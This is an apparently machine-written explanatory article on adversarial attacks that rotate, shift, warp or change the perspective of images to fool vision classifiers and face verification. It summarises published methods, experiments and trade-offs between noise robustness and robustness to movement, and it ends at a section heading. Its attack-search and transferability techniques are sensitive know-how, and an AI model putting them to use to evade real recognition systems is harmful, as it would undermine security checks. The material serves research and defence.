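# Adversarial attacks that move pixels: rotation, deformation and pose as a threat to vision systems

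## Images, coordinates and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an image that makes the system give a wrong answer, although a person looking at the image would still give the right one. The systems discussed here are neural networks that name the object in a photograph, estimate which way a head or a camera points, or decide whether two photographs show the same face. Most research on such attacks concerns noise, where the attacker adds a small number to each pixel. A second family of attacks moves pixels instead of changing their colours. The attacker rotates, shifts, rescales or shears the picture, warps part of it, or views the object from a new angle.

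Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied the simplest members of this second family, rotations and shifts. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. Understanding either kind of attack requires a little mathematics, mostly school geometry.

### Images and classifiers

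A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has coordinates, a column x and a row y, and holds one number if the image is grey or three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it contains 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. Researchers usually scale the numbers to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An attacker can change the numbers or move them to different positions on the grid.

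A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns one of k labels, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". The network computes a score for each label, converts the scores to probabilities and returns the most probable label. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over many images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes one image to increase the loss.

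### Adversarial examples and the ℓp norm

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that made the network f assign that label, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, and searched over the weight. They found a hard-to-see change that caused a misclassification for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

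Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Digits covered in noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, were hard to read, yet the accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought it to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". A network can do well under typical disturbances and still fail under a chosen one, and the same is true of rotations.

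Researchers measure how small a change is with a family of functions called ℓp norms. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker changes them by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.2.

| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many pixels changed | 3 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | about 0.245 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.2 |

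ℓ0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling every change doesn't change its value. A limit such as "ℓ∞ at most 0.03" defines a neighbourhood around the original image, and the attacker may pick any image inside it.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) formally define adversarial examples in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Given an image that the network and a human label alike, a second image is an adversarial example if the human gives it the same label as the first, the network gives it a different one, and the ℓp distance between the two images is at most d. They add that the definition covers any such mismatch between human and network, whether or not an adversary caused it.

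The distance condition is the weak part of the definition because it stands in for "looks the same to a person", which nobody knows how to define rigorously. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, closeness in an ℓp norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary. A slightly rotated photograph can be very far from the original by this measure. Dropping the distance condition extends the definition to rotated images, but it then needs another way to limit the attacker, which for a rotation is naturally a maximum angle.

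### Threat models and access

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and to what end. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by which property of the system the attacker wants to violate, what capabilities and access the attacker has, and what the attacker knows about how the system learned. Altering an image to get a wrong answer from a finished system counts as an evasion attack, whereas poisoning involves tampering with the training data.

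SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* gives the usual names for attacks according to how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system completely. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of it, for instance the network's architecture but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model. Many black-box attackers can still send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer could, which is called query-only access.

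An attacker's access to the model determines which search methods they can use. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and follow it. An attacker who can only query the model has to try candidates and keep what works. An attacker with neither kind of access may still succeed by building the example on a substitute network, because Szegedy and colleagues found that some of the examples they built against one network also fooled others, including networks they had trained on separate data.

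### How a program moves an image

Software rotates or stretches an image by working backwards from the output. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, a chapter of the manual for a widely used open-source vision library, explains that for each output pixel, the software computes the position in the source image that it comes from and copies the value found there. Every output pixel then gets exactly one value. The more obvious method, moving each source pixel to its new place, works badly. When a row of four pixels is stretched to eight, every second place in the new row stays empty, and when a row is shrunk, several pixels land on the same spot.

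Two difficulties remain. The computed position usually falls between pixels, and sometimes it falls outside the image altogether.

The standard remedy for the first is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more. Say the source position is x = 10.3, y = 5.6, and the four neighbours have these values on a scale from 0 to 255:

| | column 10 | column 11 |
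|---|---|---|
| row 5 | 100 | 200 |
| row 6 | 40 | 80 |

The position lies three tenths of the way from column 10 to column 11. Interpolating between these columns gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 along row 5 and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 along row 6. The position lies six tenths of the way from row 5 to row 6, so the result is 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 52 = 83.2. A cruder method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, rounds the position to column 10, row 6 and copies the value there, 40.

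Moving an image can change its pixel values through interpolation. A shift by a whole number of pixels copies values exactly, but a shift by half a pixel averages neighbours, which turns a checkerboard of single-pixel black and white squares into uniform grey. Bicubic interpolation, a smoother method that fits a curve through more pixels, can instead overshoot and produce values below 0 or above 255, according to the manual page for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* in the deep-learning library PyTorch. Resampling may therefore account for a small part of a network's failure on a rotated image.

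Padding supplies values for positions outside the image. If a row of pixels with values 5, 7, 9, 4 is shifted two places to the right, the last two output pixels are 5 and 7, and padding fills the first two. PyTorch offers three modes. Zero padding gives 0, 0, 5, 7 and shows up as a black wedge or stripe. Border padding repeats the edge pixel and gives 5, 5, 5, 7. Reflection padding mirrors the image at its edge and gives 7, 5, 5, 7.

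The choice of padding can affect results. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black padding and tested them with mirrored padding, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly. They also worried that networks might fail because rotation pushes the corners of the picture out of the frame, removing part of the object. To check, they put the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and the networks still failed.

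### Why the gradient reaches the angle

In the interpolation above, the result depends smoothly on the source position. Moving the position right by a tenth of a pixel, to x = 10.4, changes the result from 83.2 to 89.6. The rate of change follows from the neighbours' values and is 0.4 × (200 − 100) + 0.6 × (80 − 40) = 64 grey levels per pixel of movement. Nearest-neighbour copying has no such rate, because the value stays at 40 until the position crosses the halfway line and then jumps.

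Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, turned this into a component that fits inside a neural network. It has three parts. A small network reads the image and outputs the parameters of a transformation, a second part computes the source position for every output pixel, and a third does the interpolation. Because each step has a derivative, the chain rule links the whole sequence: how the loss changes with each output pixel, how that pixel changes with its source position, and how the source position changes with the angle or shift. Multiply the three, add up over all pixels, and the result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle itself. (At exact pixel positions the slope has a kink, and the method uses a one-sided value, a sub-gradient.)

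Jaderberg and colleagues designed a component to improve recognition. It learned to turn tilted digits upright before classification, using only the digits' labels as a training signal. On rotated MNIST digits, it cut the error of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, from 1.2% to 0.7%. Engstrom and colleagues used the same technique to find angles and shifts that raise the loss. The loss has a gradient with respect to angle and shift, but following it may not lead to the worst rotation, and a search over all allowed angles and shifts may do better.

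### The affine map

Rotation, shift, scaling and shear are all cases of one formula with six parameters, the affine map. It sends a point (x, y) to

x′ = a·x + b·y + t₁
y′ = c·x + d·y + t₂

| Transformation | a | b | c | d | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by (p, q) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | p | q |
| Scale by s | s | 0 | 0 | s | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by θ | cos θ | −sin θ | sin θ | cos θ | 0 | 0 |
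| Horizontal shear by k | 1 | k | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A shear slides each row sideways in proportion to its height, like pushing the top of a deck of cards. Affine maps keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Each affine map is defined by six numbers, which can be worked out from three points and their destinations if the points do not lie on one line. Those six numbers can move every pixel in an image. A flow field needs far more numbers because it gives each pixel its own displacement.

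The rotation row assumes that the origin (0, 0) is the centre of the image. A 30-degree rotation (cosine 0.866, sine 0.5) takes the point (100, 0) to (86.6, 50). The point moves 13.4 pixels horizontally and 50 vertically, or about 52 in a straight line. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves only about 5, and the centre does not move at all, whereas a shift moves every point the same distance. In a 299-by-299 image, the corners move about 109 pixels and leave the frame.

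The program works backwards from the output image. To fill the output pixel at (87, 50), it applies the opposite rotation to get the source position (100.34, −0.20), which lies between four pixels, and interpolates between them. Papers differ in which direction their formulas describe. Engstrom and colleagues give the formula for where a pixel goes, while Jaderberg and colleagues give the one for where an output pixel comes from, so the same matrix describes opposite movements in the two papers.

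The origin also matters, because many programs place it at the top-left corner, and a plain rotation about that point would move much of the picture out of view. OpenCV's rotation function takes the intended centre as an input and adds the shift that keeps that point fixed.

### Comparing faces

Face verification determines whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and is trained so that photographs of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The system then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and declares a match if the similarity reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and two photographs of one woman score 0.62. If a change to one of them lowers the score to 0.35,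 the system rejects her, which is a false non-match. If a stranger's photograph rises from 0.10 to 0.45 against hers, the system accepts the stranger, which is a false match. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. An attacker needs a false non-match to avoid recognition or a false match to pass as somebody else.

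## How moving pixels differs from changing their values

Subtract a photograph from its rotated copy and the result is a grid of numbers. Add that grid back to the photograph and the rotated copy returns exactly:

T(x) = x + (T(x) − x)

So any coordinate transformation, which moves image content without changing its colours, is also an additive perturbation, which adds a number to each pixel. The two kinds of attack differ in which changes they permit.

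Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, write both sets out. For noise with a budget of ε, and for a rotation by θ followed by a shift of (p, q), they are

noise: { x + Δ : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

movement: { T(x; θ, p, q) : |θ| ≤ θmax, |p| ≤ pmax, |q| ≤ qmax }

An attacker who adds noise can choose any grid Δ whose entries are all small. An attacker who moves pixels can choose only grids that a permitted rotation and shift can produce, but the entries of those grids can be as large as the picture's contrast.

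### Neither set contains the other

Shifting a row of pixels with a sharp edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1 if the leftmost pixel is repeated to fill the gap. One value changes by 1, which is about 32 times a common noise budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel value. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the value at the edge by 0.1, which still exceeds the budget. The largest shift within the budget is about 0.031 of a pixel.

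Rotating, stretching or warping a uniformly grey picture leaves it unchanged if the padding repeats the edge, whereas adding noise can speckle it. More generally, bilinear interpolation only averages existing values, so apart from any black padding, a moved image has no pixel brighter than the original's brightest or darker than its darkest.

The sets do overlap. Both contain the unchanged image, and a tiny movement of a smooth picture falls within the noise budget.

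### Small movements act at edges

Write x(u) for the brightness at position u, and let τ be a small displacement. The first-order expansion is

x(u + τ) ≈ x(u) + ∇x(u) · τ

Here ∇x(u) is the image gradient (not the gradient of the loss), a vector that points in the direction of the fastest rise in brightness and whose length is the rise per pixel. The second term is the change that the movement causes. In a clear sky, where brightness might vary by 0.002 per pixel, moving half a pixel changes a value by at most 0.001. At the outline of a dark truck against that sky, where brightness might change by 0.4 per pixel, moving half a pixel across the outline changes a value by 0.2, more than six times the usual noise budget. Moving along the outline changes almost nothing, because the displacement is then at right angles to the gradient and their product is zero.

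When an attacker moves pixels slightly, the brightness at each point changes by roughly the distance moved times the rate at which brightness varies in that direction. Small movements can therefore alter the picture only where it already has edges or texture, whereas added noise can alter it anywhere. In a rotation, edges near the border change most because they move furthest. The approximation fails once pixels move further than the distance over which brightness varies steadily, so it can't be used to predict the effect of the 24-pixel shifts that Engstrom and colleagues allowed on 299-by-299 photographs.

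Because pixel differences are a poor measure of movement, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, set a separate limit on movement. They used flow fields, which give each pixel a displacement, and capped the length of the longest displacement. They found that a cap of about 1% of the image size, or 0.3 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, gave a reasonable balance between picture quality and effect. At the truck's outline, a shift of 0.3 pixels changes pixel values by 0.12, still nearly four times 8/255.

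### Three numbers against 268,203

Rotating and shifting an image involves three parameters, while adding noise to a 299-by-299 colour photograph involves 268,203. Engstrom and colleagues could test every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. With noise, even two choices per value would give a number of combinations with more than 80,000 digits.

The rotated and shifted copies of a photograph form a curved, three-dimensional surface in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The noise set is a solid box around one point on that surface, the original photograph, and a very small rotation or shift is enough to take the image outside the box.

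Rotations and shifts have few parameters, but other ways of moving pixels can have many. A flow field for the same photograph has two numbers per pixel, or 178,802 in total. For a grey image, that is twice as many numbers as the image itself has.

### Does robustness to noise carry over?

If the two kinds of attack exploited the same weakness, a network that resists noise should also resist rotation. Researchers make networks resist noise by adversarial training, in which they attack the training images with noise at each step and train on the attacked versions. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained this way by looking for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes.

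Rowe and colleagues ran a similar comparison, as did Tramèr and Boneh (2019) in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The table gives accuracy under the worst rotation and shift found. The figures for Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained networks are calculated from the averages they report.

| Experiment | Images | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
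| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | 26.02% | 1.20% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 0.0% | about 0.2% |
| Rowe and colleagues | MNIST | 0.19% | 0.57–0.64% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | about 9% |
| Rowe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25.94% | 15.50–18.51% |

The large drop on MNIST, from 26.02% to 1.20%, appears only in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. In the other two, the standard network was already at zero, so noise training could not lower its score. Engstrom and colleagues' separate figures show that their drop came from shifts. Under shifts alone, the noise-trained network scored 34.13% and the standard one 89.80%, but under rotations alone they scored nearly the same, 72.03% and 70.98%. On CIFAR-10, noise training helped slightly in two experiments and hurt in the third. It gave no useful protection against movement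 in any of the six comparisons, even though Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network withstood noise on 71.0% of images. These results do not, however, support the conclusion that noise training makes networks more vulnerable to movement in general.

Training a network against moved pixels also fails to protect it against changed pixel values. Rowe and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts until it scored 82.31% against them, but it scored 0.00% against noise.

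The results are more mixed for small warps. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports how networks trained on one attack perform against many others, including StAdv, which gives each pixel its own small displacement. A network trained on ℓ∞ noise scored 43.49% under these warps, against 69.81% for a network trained on the warps themselves. Training on ℓ2 noise gave only 5.27%. The partial carry-over from ℓ∞ training fits the expansion above, since very small movements produce small value changes. The warp-trained network, however, scored only 1.45% under ℓ∞ noise. Zhang and Wang saw less carry-over from noise training to warps. Their flows significantly cut the accuracy of a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network even when no pixel moved more than half a pixel.

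### Is there a trade-off?

A network trained on both attacks might resist both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one artificial task it nearly can't.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is a random number with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each weak feature has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02, and the strong feature has the right sign 97.7% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so it has the right sign equally often, and a classifier could rely on either.

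Suppose an attacker can add noise of up to 2η, here 0.04, to each feature. Pushing every feature that far against the label changes the mean of the sum from 200y to −200y, and a classifier that relies on the sum is then wrong 97.7% of the time. The same push barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier has to rely on that feature to resist the noise.

A rotation or shift instead moves the features, which lie on a grid. A small movement can carry the strong feature to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels each way). A classifier that uses only the original position then gets a weak feature, which is barely better than a coin toss. It also can't identify the strong feature by its value, because the weak features vary enough that a value near 1 is not unusual among them. A classifier that ignores all N positions and adds up the remaining features is unaffected by movement,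 but it relies on the weak features again, and noise reverses those.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on the data distribution they study, any classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches random guessing as N grows. They add that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

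Their own experiments support this caution. On MNIST, separate networks reached 91.4% against noise and 94.6% against movement. The best single network, trained on whichever attack was worse for each image, scored 83.8% against an attacker who could choose either. Without any trade-off, it could have reached 91.4%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 65.7%, where 71.0% was possible. The trade-off lowered accuracy by five to eight points, so the two kinds of robustness conflict but are far from mutually exclusive.

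Some of that loss in robustness may come from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a rotated CIFAR-10 image can be recognized by its black corners. A system could send images with black corners to the movement-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one, and get the best possible average. A network trained on both attacks together didn't learn to do this.

Rowe and colleagues did better by randomly choosing noise, movement or both for each training image. The resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 49.45% against their stronger noise attack and 76.01% against movement, while a network trained on noise alone scored 53.01% and 18.51%. Such a small loss against noise and large gain against movement are hard to reconcile with any strict trade-off between the two in photographs.

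Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), looked at random movement, which is closer to what a camera meets in ordinary use. They also proved a limit for an artificial task. If accuracy under noise is at least 1 − e, then accuracy under random movement is at most e·r/(1 − r), where r is how often a single strong feature agrees with the label. When r is one half, the two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used noise of 8/255 and random rotations over the full circle:

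| Training | No attack | Noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| Noise | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| Rotations, then both, gradually harder | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

Training on one attack after the other erased what the network had learned first. Raising the difficulty of both together preserved much of the robustness to each, but accuracy on unaltered photographs was 26 points lower than with standard training. The table alone is weak evidence that rotation training reduces robustness to noise, because the standard network had almost no such robustness at 8/255. Kamath and colleagues' plots at smaller budgets are stronger evidence, because they show that networks trained on wider rotations withstood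 noise less well.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mechanism by which ignoring shifts can make a classifier more vulnerable to small changes in pixel values. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it must give the same answer however far the image shifts, with pixels that leave on one side re-entering on the other, all its weights have to be equal, so it can measure only average brightness. Two 784-pixel images with 10 and 11 white pixels on black differ in average brightness by about 0.0013, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by about that much is enough to make the images indistinguishable to the classifier, wherever the white pixels are. Singla and colleagues extend the argument to some very wide neural networks in simple cases. Practical networks aren't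 linear and can use much more than average brightness.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) offers newer evidence on the other side. It compares ordinary convolutional networks with equivariant ones, whose internal features rotate or rescale along with the image. The equivariant networks withstood adversarial attacks significantly better without any adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues had found that rotation-equivariant networks also lose robustness to noise as the range of rotations in their training data widens. The two findings are compatible because the first study varied the architecture and the second varied the training data. Together, the experiments suggest that the loss of robustness depends on the network's architecture and training, and the theorems don't predict its size.

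### Both at once

Nothing forces an attacker to choose. Zhang and Wang write the joint attack as

x′ = T(x, ω) + δ

where ω is the flow field and δ the noise, each with its own budget. Engstrom and colleagues combined noise with rotations and shifts and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up. That is what one would expect if the two attacks mostly exploit different weaknesses.

Tramèr and Boneh tested a more limited attacker, who can combine the two kinds of attack but only by using part of each, such as 40% of the permitted rotation and shift and 60% of the permitted noise. Compared with making the attacker choose one kind, allowing this mix still lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Rowe and colleagues consider the split an unreasonable restriction and allow the full amount of both. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on the worse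 of the two attacks for each image, scored 49.86% when the attacker had to pick one and 14.25% when the attacker could use both. Showing that a network resists noise and rotation separately therefore doesn't establish that it resists them together.

### Is it really an attack?

A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, so sceptics can call the comparison with invisible noise unfair. Zhang and Wang make this complaint about rotations and shifts, and it is one of their reasons for working with movements of a fraction of a pixel. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) answer the general objection in *Adversarial Examples*, arguing that a machine can't tell a small perturbation from a large one, so both have the same impact on security. Early research on evading spam filters also allowed large changes, letting the attacker rewrite the entire email. Visibility matters where a person inspects the image. Even there,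 a tilted photograph doesn't look tampered with, since people take them all the time, although the black wedges that some software leaves in the corners can reveal the edit.

Others would call these failures ordinary distribution shift. Most training photographs are upright, so on this view a network fails on tilted ones because they are unfamiliar, and no attacker is needed to explain it. This view has considerable merit. Serban and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in the inputs that should not affect the answer, such as brighter test images, and note that some researchers regard adversarial examples as a case of it. However, the usual remedies for covariate shift don't help against adversarial examples. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, random rotations and shifts reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 60.93%, which is a reliability problem even without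 an attacker.

But choosing the worst movement cut the same network's accuracy to 2.80%. A network trained on random rotations and shifts from the range the attacker could use scored 90.92% on random movements and 58.90% on the worst ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the figures were 68.60% and 32.90%. The attacker's choice of movement explains this gap, since training had already made the network familiar with tilted images.

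The most serious objection concerns labels. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a network that then answers "9" is right. An attack counts only if it is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. No formula guarantees this, so researchers restrict the range of movement and rely on judgement. Rotating a digit by thirty degrees is safe. A half-turn is safe for a photograph of a frog but not for a 6, an arrow on a road sign or the letter M. Kamath and colleagues measured how often a network keeps its answer under rotations of up to 180 degrees, on both MNIST digits and photographs. By that measure, a network that still calls an upside-down 6 a 6 gets credit for a mistake.

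Objects pushed out of the frame don't explain most of the failures either. When Engstrom and colleagues placed images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cropped, the standard ImageNet network's accuracy under the worst movement was 15.38%, compared with 31.42% with cropping.

Noise can also make an image's label wrong if the budget is large. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A small ε avoids this for nearly any task, but the safe range of rotation differs between tasks and sometimes between labels. If a system estimates which way a head is tilted, for example, rotating the image changes the right answer, and the evaluator has to correct for that.

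### Transformations inside noise attacks

Papers on noise attacks also rotate and distort images, for two purposes that are easy to confuse with the attacks discussed so far.

One is to make noise survive handling. Noise computed for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves a little, which is a nuisance for an attacker who wants to print a sticker and put it on a real object. The remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to look for a single noise pattern that works on average over many random rotations, scales and shifts. Compare the two searches:

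movement attack: choose θ to maximise L(T(x; θ))

expectation over transformation: choose δ to maximise the average over random θ of L(T(x + δ; θ))

L is the network's loss on the correct label. In the first search, the attacker chooses the angle. In the second, the attacker chooses the noise but doesn't control the angle, so the noise has to work whatever the angle turns out to be.

The other purpose is to make noise transfer from one network to another. Noise computed on a substitute network tends to fit the quirks of that network and lose its effect elsewhere. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, counter this with perspective distortions, the kind that make a square sign look like a lopsided quadrilateral when seen from the side. A perspective map has eight parameters, two more than an affine map:

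u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

When h₃₁ and h₃₂ are both zero, the denominator is 1 and the map is affine. Otherwise, parallel lines can converge, though straight lines stay straight. Since four points and their destinations determine the map, Liang and colleagues shift the four corners of the image at random and solve for the eight numbers. They do this for many copies of the image, combine the loss gradients, and use the result to update the noise on the original. The target network receives the undistorted image plus this noise, which stays within an ℓ∞ bound.

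Liang and colleagues used a common network (ResNet-50) as the substitute and a network of a different design (ConViT) as the target. The noise succeeded on 13.7% of images when they used no distortions, 41.3% with affine distortions and 49.3% with perspective ones. Two kinds of flexible, rubber-like warping allowed more freedom but helped less than either, reaching 23.0% and 37.5%. Liang and colleagues suspect that these warps disturb the direction of the gradient, whereas perspective maps preserve the object's geometry. The percentages measure how well noise transfers, so they aren't evidence that changes of viewpoint fool ConViT.

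We can tell these attacks apart by setting the noise to zero. An attack that moves pixels remains, because the image is still rotated or warped. Expectation over transformation leaves only an ordinary object seen from various angles, and Liang and colleagues' method leaves only the original photograph.

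## Searching over rotation, shift, scale and shear

An attacker who may only rotate, shift, rescale or shear a picture has at most six numbers to choose, the six entries of the affine map. From here on, θ stands for the whole list of chosen numbers, T(x; θ) for the transformed picture, and Θ for the attack space, the set of values the attacker may choose from. Engstrom and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem:

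choose θ in Θ to maximise L(T(x; θ), y)

L is the network's loss and y is the correct label. The attack can combine any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way with any shift of up to roughly 10% of the picture's width in each direction (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet).

The attacker wants a wrong answer, and the loss measures this only indirectly. If the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability, so the answer is right. Above 0.69, the answer may be right or wrong, depending on how the remaining probability is spread across the other labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, avoid this ambiguity by minimising the margin. This is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so it is negative exactly when the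 network is wrong.

### The smallest transformation that fools a network

Fixing Θ in advance is useful if you know how far a camera might tilt. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, set no such limit and measured how far an image has to move before a classifier changes its answer:

minimise d(e, τ) / ‖x‖ over all τ such that f(T(x; τ)) ≠ f(x)

Here τ is a transformation, e is the transformation that changes nothing, d is a distance between the two, and ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the image, which makes bright and dark pictures comparable. The result is the invariance score for that image, and a higher score means the classifier is harder to fool.

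The difficult part is defining the distance d. It can't be computed directly from the parameters, because adding degrees to pixels makes no sense. The ℓ2 difference between the two pictures doesn't work either, because it stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position. For example, if a black picture has one white pixel, moving that pixel one place changes two values by 1, which gives an ℓ2 difference of √2, or about 1.41. Moving it ten places gives the same difference.

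Fawzi and Frossard use the geodesic distance, which measures the length of the journey. Imagine transforming the picture gradually and adding up the ℓ2 size of every tiny change on the way:

length of a path = ∫ ‖dI/dt‖ dt

I(t) is the image at time t. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that passes only through transformed copies of the original. Moving the white pixel one place adds 1.41 to the distance, so moving it ten places gives 14.1. A nearly plain image can rotate a long way before the distance becomes large, whereas the distance for a finely textured image rises with every degree.

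Manitest searches for the nearest fooling transformation on a grid of parameters, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. It starts from the untouched image and repeatedly checks the classifier's label at the closest grid point it hasn't yet examined. It stops if the label has changed; otherwise it updates the distances of the neighbouring points and continues. The method, called Fast Marching, is nearly the same as Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest routes through a road network, but it also considers paths that cut between grid points. Fawzi and Frossard concede that they have no theoretical guarantee of accurate distances here, though they found the estimates good in practice.

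The results showed that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. On MNIST, a small convolutional network and a classifier built on hand-designed features had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8%, but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased the invariance score. Even so, for images with average or lower scores, a person could hardly tell the original from the transformed copy that fooled the classifier.

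Manitest becomes slow as parameters are added, because the number of grid points grows exponentially. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient method, ManiFool:

1. Compute the change in pixel values that would most quickly close the gap between the score of the correct label and that of one rival label.
2. Find the closest change to this that a small rotation, shift, rescaling or shear can actually produce.
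3. Apply that small transformation, choosing the step size that closes the gap most and carrying over part of the previous step's direction.
4. Repeat until the label changes, then combine all the steps into one transformation.
5. Do the same for the other likely labels and keep the shortest result.

They compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits:

| What may change | ManiFool score | ManiFool time | Manitest score | Manitest time |
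|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shift | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scale and shift | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Shift, rotation and scale | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores are 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's because it sometimes misses a smaller transformation that would cause a misclassification. With four parameters, it is nearly ten times as fast as Manitest. That speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test ImageNet networks under full affine transformations, including shear. Deeper networks were more invariant within each family of designs, but this didn't always hold between families. The 18-layer ResNet-18 was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG-16.

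Engstrom and colleagues object that a geodesic score is harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts, and that nobody knows how close a gradient method comes to the true minimum. The first objection is fair, because engineers can check whether a camera ever tilts by 30 degrees, but a score of 1.4 doesn't correspond to anything they could check on the camera. The timing experiment partly answers the second objection for MNIST but leaves it open for ImageNet, where a comparison with Manitest would have taken too long.

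### Gradient ascent, grid search and worst-of-k

Engstrom and colleagues searched their box in three ways.

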